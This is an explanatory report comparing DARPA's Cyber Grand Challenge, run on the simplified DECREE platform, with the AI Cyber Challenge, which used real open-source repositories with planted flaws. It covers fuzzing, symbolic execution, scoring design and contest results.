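# Simplified environments and real codebases in DARPA's automated security competitions

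## The two competitions and what is being compared

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has run two public competitions for computer systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) ran from 2014 to 2016. It used programs that several groups of programmers had written for the contest. These ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system derived from Linux. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA organised with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, used copies of real open-source projects, including the curl download tool and the Wireshark network analyser. In both contests, the organisers planted flaws so they knew what there was to find.

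Organisers who write their own test programs can score thousands of submissions by machine, but a system that does well on those programs may do badly on ordinary software. Using ordinary software makes the contest more realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell which submissions are correct. DARPA tried both approaches on much the same task, about nine years apart.

### Vulnerabilities and the tools that find them

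A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its makers did not intend, such as crash, reveal private data or run an attacker's commands. Many vulnerabilities in the programming language C come from the handling of memory. A C program might set aside 64 bytes for a user's name, but the language does not check that the name fits. If the programmer forgets the check, a 100-byte name overwrites whatever lies next in memory, and an attacker can choose those extra bytes. A similar missing check caused the Heartbleed bug, which let strangers read a server's memory. The bug was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before it was discovered in 2014, and DARPA (2016) cited it as an example of why finding flaws needed to be automated.

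A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and patches such flaws without human help. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) reports that each system in the CGC received a compiled program that it had never seen and that certainly contained a flaw. The system had to return a repaired version and a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates the flaw to the referee when it is run. The proof matters because a claim that some line of code looks dangerous is easy to make but may take an expert hours to check, while a referee can run a crashing input in seconds.

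Most of these systems rely on fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. A typical fuzzer starts from a few valid samples, changes some of their bytes at random and runs the program on the changed inputs. If one of them reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Each run takes little computing, and the method needs no understanding of the program, but it rarely gets past narrow conditions. If the program continues only when four particular bytes hold one exact value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries.

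Fuzzing also needs a way to detect failures, because a program that reads one byte past the end of a memory block often gets harmless garbage and keeps running. A sanitizer is code added during compilation that checks for such faults, stops the program when one occurs, and reports where it happened. Different sanitizers catch different faults, so a system that runs the wrong one can trigger a flaw without detecting it.

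A large code library has no single entry point for input, so fuzzing it requires a harness, a small program that takes a block of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to one part of the codebase, such as the routine that reads an image file. Whoever writes the harness decides which code the fuzzer can reach, so a good harness already reflects some human judgement about where to look.

Symbolic execution can find inputs that meet the narrow conditions that stop a fuzzer. The tool treats the input as an unknown, *x*, and writes down the condition at each branch of the program. If some code runs only when 3*x* + 1 = 22, a mathematical solver returns *x* = 7 at once. The difficulty is the number of paths through a program, since thirty independent yes-or-no branches in a row give about a billion. Many systems therefore fuzz until progress stops, solve for the condition blocking it, and then resume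 fuzzing. Unlike CGC teams, AIxCC teams could also use large language models, which can read source code and propose inputs or repairs.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA accepted both self-funded teams and a smaller group that it paid to take part. It named seven of the paid teams in June 2014 and kept registration open until November (DARPA, 2014). DARPA (2015) reports that 104 teams registered and 28 completed two dry runs to reach the qualifying event in June 2015. The event was a form of capture the flag, a contest in which security experts attack and defend deliberately flawed software. The machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, whereas human players usually get 48 hours for about 10. Together, the teams fixed all 590 flaws that the developers knew about. Seven teams, three of them from the paid group, qualified for the final, and each received $750,000 to prepare.

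The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, alongside the DEF CON hacking conference. It lasted 96 rounds, a little over nine hours, and involved 82 programs, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, an archive of the contest's programs and results. Each machine defended its own copies of the programs and attacked those of its six opponents. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million. Xandra, from the team TECHx, took $1 million, and Mechanical Phish, from the Shellphish group in Santa Barbara, took $750,000. The organisers of DEF CON's capture-the-flag tournament then invited Mayhem to play against human teams.

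### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Biden administration announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023, with almost $20 million in prizes (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software*, 2023). By December the total had grown to $29.5 million (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes*, 2023). Up to seven small businesses could win $1 million each at the start, seven semifinal winners would get $2 million each, and the rest would go to the winners of the final. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed credits for their models and computing services.

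The semifinal, in August 2024, cut 42 entrants to seven finalists. The test material came from five widely used projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them. They also found one bug in SQLite3 that nobody had planted.

The final had three unscored practice rounds before its scored round, which began on 26 June 2025, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). The finalists' systems then ran on their own for about 143 hours. DARPA announced the result at DEF CON on 8 August. Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, won $4 million. The New York security firm Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a US and South Korean team, won $1.5 million. Shellphish, third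 in 2016, came fifth.

Together the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to the corrected count in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real zero-days, which are vulnerabilities previously unknown to the projects' maintainers. DARPA reported 18 of these when it announced the winners, but Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 across 10 projects in *SoK* (2026). Their study is the fullest account of the final because they had the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. Several of them had also competed for Team Atlanta.

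### Realism, scorability and transfer

Realism is how closely the conditions of a contest match those of everyday security work. Scorability is how easily, repeatably and correctly the organisers can decide whether each submission is right. A check can be easy and repeatable without being correct. For example, if the organisers only rerun the crashing input, they will accept a patch that hides the crash but leaves the flaw in place.

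Price and colleagues, who helped design the CGC's scoring, listed real-world relevance and automated evaluation among their aims. Evaluation had to be automated because there were too many submissions to mark by hand. They described the task as building a "sufficiently realistic, yet distinct and protected arena".

Transfer is the extent to which systems, methods or rankings from a contest hold up on software outside it. One of these can transfer without the others. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported in *OSS-CRS* that all seven AIxCC finalists' systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists. The researchers, most of whom had worked on the winning system, moved that system to their own framework, where it found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 open-source projects. So its methods worked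 outside the contest after the researchers had rebuilt the system around them. Porting one system does not show whether the ranking would also hold.

Organisers can make one part of a contest realistic and leave another artificial, so it helps to compare the contests on six separate aspects of realism.

The *target code* is the software being examined. Real projects are large, awkward to build and shaped by years of other people's decisions, all of which can break a tool before it starts looking for bugs. The *flaws* are the mistakes to be found. A flaw that someone recently inserted on purpose may differ in kind, depth or position from one that a programmer made by accident and reviewers missed.

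*Entry points* are the places where input enters a program. In everyday work, an analyst has to find them and judge whether an attacker could reach them. The *oracle* is the automatic procedure that checks whether a submission is correct. Outside a contest, a complete oracle is rare, so people decide whether a crash matters and whether a repair is good.

*Running conditions* cover the operating system, the time limit, the budget and other sources of variation around the program. According to *What is DECREE?* (2016), a post by LegitBS, the group that then ran the DEF CON tournament, the same starting conditions and input should give the same run every time on DECREE. Ordinary systems do not guarantee this. The last point of comparison is the *reception of findings by maintainers*, the people who look after a project. They may accept a report, ignore it, or fix the problem in another way.

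| Part of realism | CGC, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Price and colleagues | AIxCC final, from Zhang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target code | Artificial: small network services written for the contest, supplied as compiled code | Real: 48 scored challenge projects from 24 repositories of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines, in C or Java, with source |
| Flaws | Planted: at least one memory error in each program | Mostly planted: 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past real ones; real zero-days could also score |
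| Entry points | Uniform: every planted flaw reachable from network input | Supplied: 1 to 55 ready-made harnesses per repository; 5 further projects without harnesses did not count |
| Oracle | Automatic throughout: proofs of vulnerability, plus the authors' own tests of function and performance | Automatic for crashes; for patches, automatic checks followed by human review |
| Running conditions | Artificial: DECREE, no access to files, rounds of about five minutes | Mixed: real build tools on rented cloud machines, almost no internet, 6 or 12 hours per project, $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of model credits per team |
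| Reception by maintainers | None: the programs had no maintainers | Outside the score: real flaws went to maintainers, planted ones had nobody to receive them |

AIxCC therefore combined real target code with flaws that were mostly planted and harnesses that were supplied. The harnesses are a borderline case. Many maintainers have them in everyday work, since they came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, but a system that receives one does not have to work out where hostile input could enter.

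The CGC also had some realistic elements. One of its practice programs recreated MS08-067, a real Windows vulnerability, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of released samples*. Some of its programs also contained accidental flaws, as real software does. Chris (2017), a CGC organiser writing on the Dailydave security mailing list, reported that competitors proved flaws in 20 of the final's programs, and that in at least 5 of them they found unintended vulnerabilities.

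The results of the two contests are not directly comparable because so many conditions changed at once. CGC finalists proved flaws in 20 of 82 programs, about a quarter, while AIxCC finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent. The higher rate in AIxCC, which used real code, does not by itself show that real code made the task easier. CGC systems had only compiled code, a program might stay in play for as little as an hour and a half, and opponents could replace a program with a patched version during the game. AIxCC systems had source code, harnesses, several hours per project and language models.

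The organisers also set the difficulty. The CGC's organisers asked challenge writers for programs ranging from challenging to beyond the state of the art. In AIxCC, Zhang and colleagues found that off-the-shelf fuzzers, given the right harness and up to six hours, could trigger 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers had meant some of these to be easy to find, because they wanted to test patching and the sorting of duplicate reports.

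## DECREE: what the Cyber Grand Challenge removed and why

DARPA released DECREE on 3 June 2014, two years before the final, so teams had time to adapt their tools to it. DARPA (2014) described it as a platform for small, isolated test programs. An ordinary operating system offers programs many services, such as opening files, reading the clock and starting other programs. DECREE's designers kept only those a small network service needs to receive bytes, process them and reply. Many of the services they left out can make a program behave differently from one run to the next, and a referee rerunning a submission needs the same result each time.

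### The seven system calls

A program must make a system call, a numbered request to the operating system, to reach the network or the disk. DECREE has seven system calls, whereas *CGC Monitor* (Thompson and Vidas, 2018), a talk by two people who worked on the contest for about three years, puts the number in a modern operating system in the hundreds.

| Number | Call | What it does |
|---|---|---|
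| 1 | `_terminate` | Ends the program and reports a status number |
| 2 | `transmit` | Sends bytes over a connection |
| 3 | `receive` | Takes in bytes from a connection, up to a maximum that the program sets |
| 4 | `fdwait` | Waits until a connection is ready or a time limit runs out |
| 5 | `allocate` | Obtains a block of memory |
| 6 | `deallocate` | Gives a block of memory back |
| 7 | `random` | Fills a block of memory with random bytes |

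Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS) documents these calls in its reference manual, *CGC Application Binary Interface*. According to the manual, the designers wanted as few ways into the operating system as possible, while still letting authors write programs that resemble real services and contain memory errors. With few exceptions, the calls behave like their Linux counterparts, so a team that already had a Linux tool could adapt it.

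### What the designers left out

DECREE programs cannot create, change or open files, a restriction LegitBS described as a tradeoff for making them repeatable. They also start without command-line arguments or environment variables, the settings Linux passes to a program at startup. Apart from random numbers, all their input arrives over a connection. To repeat a test, the referee only had to send the same bytes again, without first restoring a disk. Competitors did not have to work out which files or settings an attacker might control.

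Each new connection started a fresh copy of the program, which ended when the connection closed. DARPA also barred copies from sharing memory or saving data for later copies. One test therefore could not affect the next, and the referee could run them in any order. The same rule excluded a familiar real-world attack, in which someone stores malicious data on a server in one visit and it causes harm in a later one.

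Linux programs can run several threads, strands of execution that share one memory. The processor switches between threads at moments that vary from run to run, so a threading bug may appear only once in a thousand runs. None of DECREE's seven system calls starts a thread or another program. DARPA still wanted some flaws that depend on the order of events, so it let an author build one challenge from several programs, which the contest software launched together and connected in a pattern the author had chosen. This probably made the contest slightly less repeatable. Thompson and Vidas explained that where the organisers could not make the contest fully repeatable, they recorded what happened so that others could reconstruct it.

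DECREE programs could not read the time. No system call returned it, and the manual does not define the behavior of processor instructions that read a cycle counter or generate random numbers. Programs got random bytes from the `random` call and from one page of random data that the system placed in memory at startup.

According to the GNU Project's *Generating Unpredictable Bytes*, Linux keeps refreshing its random numbers from physical sources such as electronic noise, so they differ on each run. DECREE used a deterministic generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. Anyone who knew a seed could predict the whole sequence, so the organisers mixed contributions from DARPA and every team into the seeds and committed to them ahead of time. Neither DARPA nor any single team could control the numbers, and the organisers could reproduce them afterwards.

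In the qualifier, a crash of the right kind was the proof of vulnerability, so crashes had to be unmistakable. When a Linux program touches memory it does not own, the system sends it a signal, which the program can catch and then keep running. On DECREE, every signal kills the program except the one for a broken connection, which the program receives as an ordinary error code. According to Legitimate Business Syndicate, a program also ends if it uses memory after releasing it with `deallocate`.

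Attackers faced fewer obstacles on DECREE than on a normal computer of 2016. Every program started with published values in the processor's registers and with its stack, the area of memory where it keeps its working data, at the same address. Linux normally randomizes such addresses each time a program starts, which breaks attacks that depend on them. DECREE also let programs execute code placed on the stack, which ordinary systems have long forbidden by default.

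Teams could add protections themselves. Mayhem rewrote programs to include several standard defences before it had found any particular flaw, according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) by Brumley, a co-founder of ForAllSecure, the company that entered Mayhem. DARPA warned competitors that defences which only stop an attacker from running code would not be enough, because an attack could score without running any.

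An ordinary C program uses a standard library for tasks such as copying text and managing memory. DECREE's library supplied only the system calls, some mathematical functions and a pair of functions for saving and restoring the processor's state, so challenge authors had to write everything else into their programs. This gave the referee one self-contained package per challenge and spared competitors from analysing a large body of shared code. However, standard routines now appeared as unnamed machine code, so a tool could not recognise a copying routine by name and replace it with a short summary, as it could on Linux.

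DARPA chose 32-bit x86 processors, the type found in older PCs, so that as many teams as possible could easily take part. Alex Rebert, captain of ForAllSecure's team, told Vamosi on *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, which the company publishes, that the team was already working on x86.

### A configuration file on Linux and on DECREE

An example shows how much work DECREE saved by leaving out files. As before, a user's name goes into a 64-byte block, but this time the program is a small server that checks the length. The client sends a length *n* and then a name of *n* bytes, and the server accepts the name if *n* is no greater than a limit *m*. An overflow needs *n* ≤ *m* and *n* > 64, so it can happen only if *m* > 64.

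On Linux, the server might read *m* from a configuration file containing the line `max_name=64`. It makes system calls to open the file, read the contents, perhaps in several pieces, and close the file, and it converts the digits to a number. A symbolic executor, which treats input as an unknown and solves for it, needs a model of each system call that describes what the call does to memory and what it returns. The file may be missing or empty, or the server may lack permission to read it, and each case sends the server down a different branch.

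The tool's designer then has to decide what the tool should assume about the file's contents. If the tool treats them as unknown, the solver can return *m* = 200 and *n* = 200 and report an overflow. But only the machine's administrator can edit the file, so an attacker may never be able to cause the overflow. If the tool uses a sample file in which *m* is 64, it reports no flaw and misses the overflow on any machine whose administrator has raised the limit to 200. Each result is correct under a particular assumption about the server's environment, so a referee would have to rule on the assumption before scoring the answer.

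DECREE has no files, so the limit has to be a constant in the program or arrive over the connection. Suppose the client sends *m* as the first byte, *x*₀, and *n* as the second, *x*₁. The tool needs a model of `receive` that places unknown bytes in memory, records how many arrived and returns zero. That number is also unknown because network data can arrive in pieces, so a careful tool tries short deliveries too. The conditions are then *x*₁ ≤ *x*₀ and *x*₁ > 64, and the solver might return 200 for both. The referee sends those two bytes and a 200-byte name to a fresh copy of the program and checks whether it crashes.

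Ned, who worked on Mayhem, told Vamosi he understood that the organisers simplified the environment to compare the quality of each team's search, rather than how well each team coped with the peculiarities of Linux. This made the comparison cleaner, but it also meant a system could win without having to model a file.

Symbolic execution was not sufficient even in DECREE's simplified environment. Brumley reported that Mayhem found 33 percent of its bugs by symbolic execution and 67 percent by fuzzing, though fuzzing often worked only after the symbolic executor had reached the right part of the code.

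### A file format that ordinary computers reject

DARPA announced DECREE as "incompatible with any other software in the world" and enforced this through its executable format, the layout of a program file on disk. A Linux program file begins with a marker containing the letters ELF, the name of the Linux format. A DECREE file has CGC in the same place and its own operating system identifier, so an ordinary Linux machine will not run it.

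According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *CGC Executable Format*, the design was meant to guarantee that the flawed programs would not run "outside of captivity" and to limit the work of adapting existing tools. The second goal is why the rest of the file closely follows the Linux layout.

The first goal mattered because DARPA planned to publish the programs together with working attacks on them. Every challenge binary was a network service with a known hole. If these programs had run on ordinary Linux, anyone who started one on an office computer could have opened that computer to strangers. The attacks were harmless elsewhere because they worked against programs that nobody used outside the contest, so a machine could produce and launch them without a person checking each one. DARPA's announcement gave safe research and experimentation as the purpose of the platform.

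The barrier is easy to get around, though, because of the second goal. The same documentation includes Legitimate Business Syndicate's *cgc2elf*, a small tool that converts a DECREE program into a Linux one. The open-source analysis tool angr opens DECREE files by substituting a Linux header for the original. The format therefore only prevents people from running the programs by accident.

Only the programs and the attacks on them ran on DECREE. The cyber reasoning systems ran on ordinary servers, and their methods were not tied to DECREE. In 2014, ForAllSecure's founders had already run an earlier Mayhem on every program in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, as Brumley wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*.

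### DARPA's other reasons

DARPA wanted the machines to do their own reasoning. Its rules described existing defences such as virus signatures as stored human knowledge, which analysts produce by studying software. A contest on familiar software would have rewarded teams for collecting such knowledge beforehand. So DARPA promised in its FAQ that the programs would follow no known network protocol and run on no known platform. The systems would have to work out each program's protocol from its compiled code. Tyler, another member of the Mayhem team, made a similar but more practical point to Vamosi, that no team could use an off-the-shelf product because no existing tool worked on DECREE without changes.

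Mike Walker, the DARPA programme manager who ran the contest, also faced a theoretical problem. Results by the mathematicians Alan Turing and Henry Rice imply that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is free of flaws. In slides from November 2013, Walker asked how anyone could hold a contest when the answers needed to name a winner are undecidable. His solution was to let the competitors test one another's programs, as human players do in capture-the-flag tournaments. The tests count only if everyone can run them on the same programs under the same conditions, which DECREE made possible.

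Walker summed up the approach in his slides as "authentic skills, synthetic software". The software would be small network services, each used only once, but analysing them would take the skills that human experts need for real programs, such as following data that a program reaches by several routes, or finding a flaw that appears only when events happen in a certain order. The configuration-file example suggests a limit to this idea, because deciding which inputs an attacker controls is also an authentic skill, and synthetic software without files, settings or stored data gives little practice in it.

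Walker gave another reason in *Machine vs. Machine* (Walker, 2015), the summary of a conference talk. He wrote that the first automated systems would not be able to compete with expert analysts or defend working networks, and he wanted to give them "a league of their own". His model was computer chess, where programmers held the first all-computer tournament in 1970 and a program beat a grandmaster in 1977. He credited this period, in which anyone could measure which program was better, with a burst of new techniques. The comparison only partly fits, because chess programs played the same game as grandmasters from the beginning, while the CGC systems defended software that no real network used.

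DARPA did try to keep the defender's position realistic. A team could replace the programs on its host and filter the traffic going to them, but not change the host's operating system or hardware. The organisers also hid the source of each connection, so a system could not protect itself by blocking its opponents' addresses and had to judge traffic by its contents.

### The challenge binaries

What DARPA called "a diverse group of software authors" wrote the programs in C and related languages. As a starting point, DARPA gave competitors a list of 39 categories of flaw from a public catalogue. Nearly all concern memory, and they include writing past the end of a block, using memory after freeing it and miscounting by one. A system could prove any flaw it found, not only the planted ones.

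Along with the flawed program, an author had to deliver tests for its normal functions, proofs of vulnerability and a repaired version. The repaired version had to pass the same tests as the original and withstand all of the author's proofs. This gave the organisers evidence, rarely available for ordinary software, that each program had a flaw that an input could trigger and that someone could fix it without breaking the program.

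The competitors received the compiled program but not the tests or the repair. In the qualifier, some programs also came with recordings of normal traffic, though DARPA warned that these might be incomplete. DECREE included sample programs and tools for running tests and proofs, so teams could practise against the same kind of checks the referee would use. DARPA planned to release the source code, tests, proofs and repairs after the contest, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive now offers researchers the challenges, submissions and scores.

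DARPA called the programs small, and Walker's slides described them as lightweight. They did different things, but all of them received bytes over a connection and replied. That uniformity helps explain how one system could handle so many. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the company's system identified vulnerabilities in 65 of the 131 qualifier programs and rewrote 94 of them. It came ninth because a separate fault lowered its score. The company concluded that automating the work of a talented software auditor was achievable, and the results are good evidence of that for these programs. But an auditor of ordinary software also has to build it, find where hostile input could enter and account for the system it runs on, and DECREE had removed most of that work.

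Some programs re-created famous flaws. Brumley reported that one challenge in the final was based on SQL Slammer, a worm that spread around the world in 2003 by sending a single network packet to vulnerable copies of Microsoft's database software. According to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (2016), the challenges built on well-known bugs and worms were among the event's highlights.

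Slammer suited DECREE because it exploited a memory error that an attacker could trigger with one message. Other famous flaws, such as Shellshock, would not have fitted. Shellshock, which became public in September 2014, let attackers run commands by hiding them in environment variables, and DECREE has neither environment variables nor a way to start another program. Historic flaws recreated on DECREE therefore show how machines handle one important family of flaws, memory errors in network services.

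### The final

Besides the prizewinners Mayhem, Xandra and Mechanical Phish, the finalists were Rubeus, Galactica, Jima and Crspy. The teams ranged from the defence contractor Raytheon to two people from the University of Idaho.

The organisers had to prevent teams from helping their machines during the match, and machines from attacking the referee. To prevent outside help, they put the computers on a raised stage, so that nobody could hide an extra network cable, and cut every connection to the outside. A robot carried the results out of the closed area on optical discs, in one direction only. Once the match had begun, the organisers themselves could not restart a service or change any of the software.

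The systems never connected to one another directly. Each one uploaded repaired programs, traffic filters and attacks to the contest's computers, which then launched the attacks. Other computers sent normal requests to every program to check that it still worked. Usually 15 challenges were in play at once, according to the score files analysed in *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016). The match opened with 10 and closed with 11.

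Thompson's group built a simulated copy of the whole contest, running on 32 servers, to catch attacks on the referee. They ran every submission in it and used monitoring software to look for signs of tampering with the operating system, but found no attempt to subvert the contest. The organisers had also fixed the version of the kernel, the operating system's core, months in advance. They went without later security updates because they were more worried that someone might slip a weakness into a new version after DARPA had announced the contest.

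Mayhem built up a lead, but Brumley wrote that after round 40 his team could tell it was no longer submitting anything. The team could see some of the match data and the temperature and power use of its rack, and Mayhem was still drawing plenty of power. The organisers refused the team's request to reboot it. Walker said that under the rule of full autonomy, Mayhem "had simply stopped playing the game". He explained that the organisers could step in only if the contest's own equipment or software had failed, and an audit had found no such failure.

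Mayhem still won. By fuzyll's published scores, it led Xandra by 8,829 points after round 37, counting from round 0, and finished 8,006 points ahead, so Xandra narrowed the gap by only 823 points in the last 58 rounds. From round 38 onwards, Mayhem never scored more in a round than fuzyll's estimate for a hypothetical system that left every program unchanged. For most of rounds 40 to 70 it scored slightly less, perhaps because some of its earlier patches were still slowing the programs down. From round 71 to round 94 the two scores were identical.

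Rebert told Vamosi that few programs were under successful attack in that part of the match and that installing a patch took a program out of service for a round, so leaving the programs alone did little harm to Mayhem's score. Mayhem built its lead in the early rounds, when it was working, but kept it because of the contest's scoring. DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) named it the presumptive winner that day, and DARPA confirmed the result the next morning after an audit.

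The team had several theories about the cause. Tyler told Vamosi that a disk in the main database machine might have failed and slowed everything down. Mayhem was taking in data faster than it could process it, and by about round 60 it was sending answers for round 58, which the contest's computers rejected. Near the end it caught one challenge that was still in play and briefly seemed to recover. Ned suspected a fault that appeared only after many hours, because the team had never rehearsed a match that long. In ordinary use, he said, engineers would have introduced the system gradually, noticed the problem and corrected it.

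DECREE had made the challenge programs repeatable, but Mayhem itself was a large system with databases, disks and queues, and nobody could reproduce its failure. The team had kept few logs because it expected to play the match only once, and it never found out what went wrong.

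## How AIxCC turned real repositories into challenges

DARPA could make DECREE programs repeatable because it had designed the system they ran on. AIxCC's organisers started with projects that other people had written, each with its own build tools, tests and ways of taking input. To turn a project into a task that a machine could score, they inserted flaws into a copy of the repository and supplied harnesses through which an input could reach those flaws. They also had to package the result so that a system could compile it unattended. This took more engineering than they had expected, and they changed the method considerably between the first published sample and the final.

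### The sample problem and the objections to it

When DARPA opened registration in December 2023, it published a sample problem and draft scoring rules and asked for comments. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* summarised the plan in January 2024. The projects could be in Java, Rust, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python, Ruby or PHP, but at least half would be C or C++ programs with memory errors. Each would come with source code, a build process that teams could modify, harnesses and a public set of functional tests.

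The sample came from the Linux kernel, where the organisers had reintroduced a vulnerability that became public in 2021. A single C function wrote past the end of a block of memory. DARPA included a sample patch but no harness, tests or build setup, so teams could study the flaw but had no ready-made way to trigger it.

Trail of Bits, which was preparing to compete, thought the format much more realistic than the CGC. Its main objection was to the reuse of old flaws. Security researchers often explain serious vulnerabilities in blog posts, and companies collect these posts to train language models. A model might therefore recognise the 2021 function and recall the published fix without analysing any code. The company expected systems built on such models to score well in the contest and then struggle elsewhere. It asked DARPA not to use any flaw disclosed before the sponsors' models had finished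 training.

Trail of Bits also objected that teams seemed likely to know all the projects in advance. They could then spend months studying the code and tuning their fuzzers and models to it, and the finished systems might need a lot of manual work to handle other code. The company proposed that DARPA keep at least 65 percent of the projects secret before each stage.

DARPA had kept stored knowledge from deciding the CGC by using only newly written programs. AIxCC used real projects, whose code and past flaws were already public, so the organisers of the final wrote new flaws instead. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the planted flaws were made by hand and inspired by known vulnerabilities, and that the purpose was to avoid contamination from training data. A model could not have seen an unpublished flaw in its training data. It could still have learned the general pattern from the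 older flaw, but human auditors also work from patterns they have seen before.

Although the flaws were new, teams could still prepare for the projects. Five of the seven finalists collected sample inputs from public sources, including OSS-Fuzz and GitHub, before the final and matched them to harnesses during the contest. This preparation is realistic, since engineers who fuzz ordinary software also reuse old inputs, but it helps most with well-known projects.

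### Google's trial on the Linux kernel

Google helped the organisers design the challenges, and its engineers also tried the Linux sample once it had a harness. Their system mostly used existing tools without AI. Using these tools was straightforward for the ordinary C and Java challenges, because the harnesses had the same form as those in OSS-Fuzz and standard fuzzers could run them directly.

The kernel was harder. A fuzzer cannot start and stop it like an ordinary program, because the kernel runs the machine on which the fuzzer itself is running. Linux developers have a specialised kernel fuzzer, Syzkaller, which generates long sequences of system calls and explores the whole kernel. But the AIxCC harness took one block of bytes and used it to exercise one part of the kernel, so Google's engineers decided that Syzkaller did not fit. They adapted AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, in several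 steps:

1. They compiled the kernel with two additions, one that records which kernel code has run and a sanitizer that reports memory errors.
2. They ran this kernel inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer.
3. Inside the virtual machine, they wrapped the supplied harness in a small program that took each input from AFL and carried out the corresponding system calls.
4. After each input, the wrapper copied the record of executed code back to AFL, so the fuzzer could tell whether the input had reached anything new.
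5. The wrapper then searched the kernel's log for a sanitizer report.

The harness itself was also faulty because it opened files and other resources without closing them. Linux limits how many a program may hold open, so fuzzing would soon have stopped working. The engineers made their wrapper close anything left open after every run. They thought starting a fresh copy of the harness each time would be more reliable but might be slower. DECREE, by design, started a fresh copy of a program for every connection.

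After all this work, AFL could run on the sample, but hours of fuzzing did not readily find the flaw unless the engineers gave it starting inputs close to one that would trigger it. They blamed the complicated input format and slow runs, and suggested that a language model could read the harness and write a script to generate inputs in roughly the right format. Six of the seven finalists later built such a component.

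Google's proposed repair method depended on how the organisers had made the task. Once a tool has an input that triggers a flaw, it can search the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw and undo that change. If the change also contains legitimate code, the tool can try undoing different parts of it until the crash stops and the tests still pass. This suits a recently inserted flaw but would often fail on an old accidental one, because the change that introduced the flaw may also have created the feature that contains it.

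### The semifinal

By August 2024 the list of languages had shrunk to C and Java. Three of the semifinal's five projects were in C (the Linux kernel, the Nginx web server and the SQLite3 database) and two were in Java (the Jenkins automation server and the Apache Tika text extractor). DARPA ran nearly 40 systems on identical copies of the five. lkmidas (2025), a core member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, recalled in *Two-year Recap* that the projects came one after another, for about four hours each. Each system officially ran only once, on a budget hundreds of times smaller than in the final.

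The systems found 22 of the 59 flaws that the organisers had planted, or 37 percent. DARPA reported that they found flaws in all five projects and patched flaws in four. Apparently, only lkmidas's team found a flaw in the kernel. Its system included Syzkaller, the fuzzer Google had rejected, and lkmidas had worked on analysing the kernel harnesses to derive their input format, the gap that Google's trial had exposed. lkmidas does not say which component found the flaw.

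The same team scored nothing on one or two of the other projects. According to its logs, the system had hit build errors the team had never tested for and had stopped working on those projects. A zero in the semifinal could therefore mean either that a system had analysed a project and found nothing, or that it had failed to compile it.

### The move to OSS-Fuzz

Preparing each repository separately had taken a great deal of engineering. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a design flaw that the semifinal exposed, and the organisers corrected it by building the final on OSS-Fuzz. Google reported that the service covered more than 1,200 projects and had helped find and fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in them. Each OSS-Fuzz project comes with build instructions and harnesses in a common form, so a system that can build and run one project can, in principle, handle the rest.

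The final's 24 repositories do not include the Linux kernel. They do include systemd, a collection of programs that start and manage services on many Linux machines, but these run on top of the kernel. According to lkmidas, the organisers removed the kernel and kept only C and Java projects compatible with OSS-Fuzz. Neither lkmidas nor Zhang and colleagues give a separate reason for dropping Linux, but Google's trial suggests one. A kernel task needed a virtual machine, a special wrapper and a different way of detecting crashes, while the other tasks could share one interface. As a result, AIxCC offers very little evidence about how well these systems handle operating system kernels, which are among the most security-critical software in use.

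Projects in the common form still differed from one another. To practise for the final, 42-b3yond-6ug gathered more than 200 publicly known flaws from over 80 OSS-Fuzz projects. Some projects were labelled C but written in C++. Others built only from source code that OSS-Fuzz fetched itself, whereas AIxCC systems had to build a copy they were given. Some failed on the modified base software that AIxCC used. The team ended up with about 80 usable flaws in about 40 projects.

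### From repository to scored task

For the final, the organisers looked for software that matters to critical infrastructure or health care, and added projects to OSS-Fuzz where necessary. Wireshark, for example, reads captured network traffic and decodes hundreds of protocols, so it must handle data that an attacker may have written. It was the largest repository in the final, with 4.9 million lines of code. The smallest, the image library libexif, had 16,000.

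The organisers planted 12 flaws in their copy of Wireshark, more than in any other project. The 63 flaws planted across the final belonged to 34 categories of weakness. Besides memory errors, these included path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to read or write files outside the intended folder, and command injection, in which the operating system runs the attacker's text as a command. DECREE could not have hosted either in its usual form, because its programs had no files and could not start other programs.

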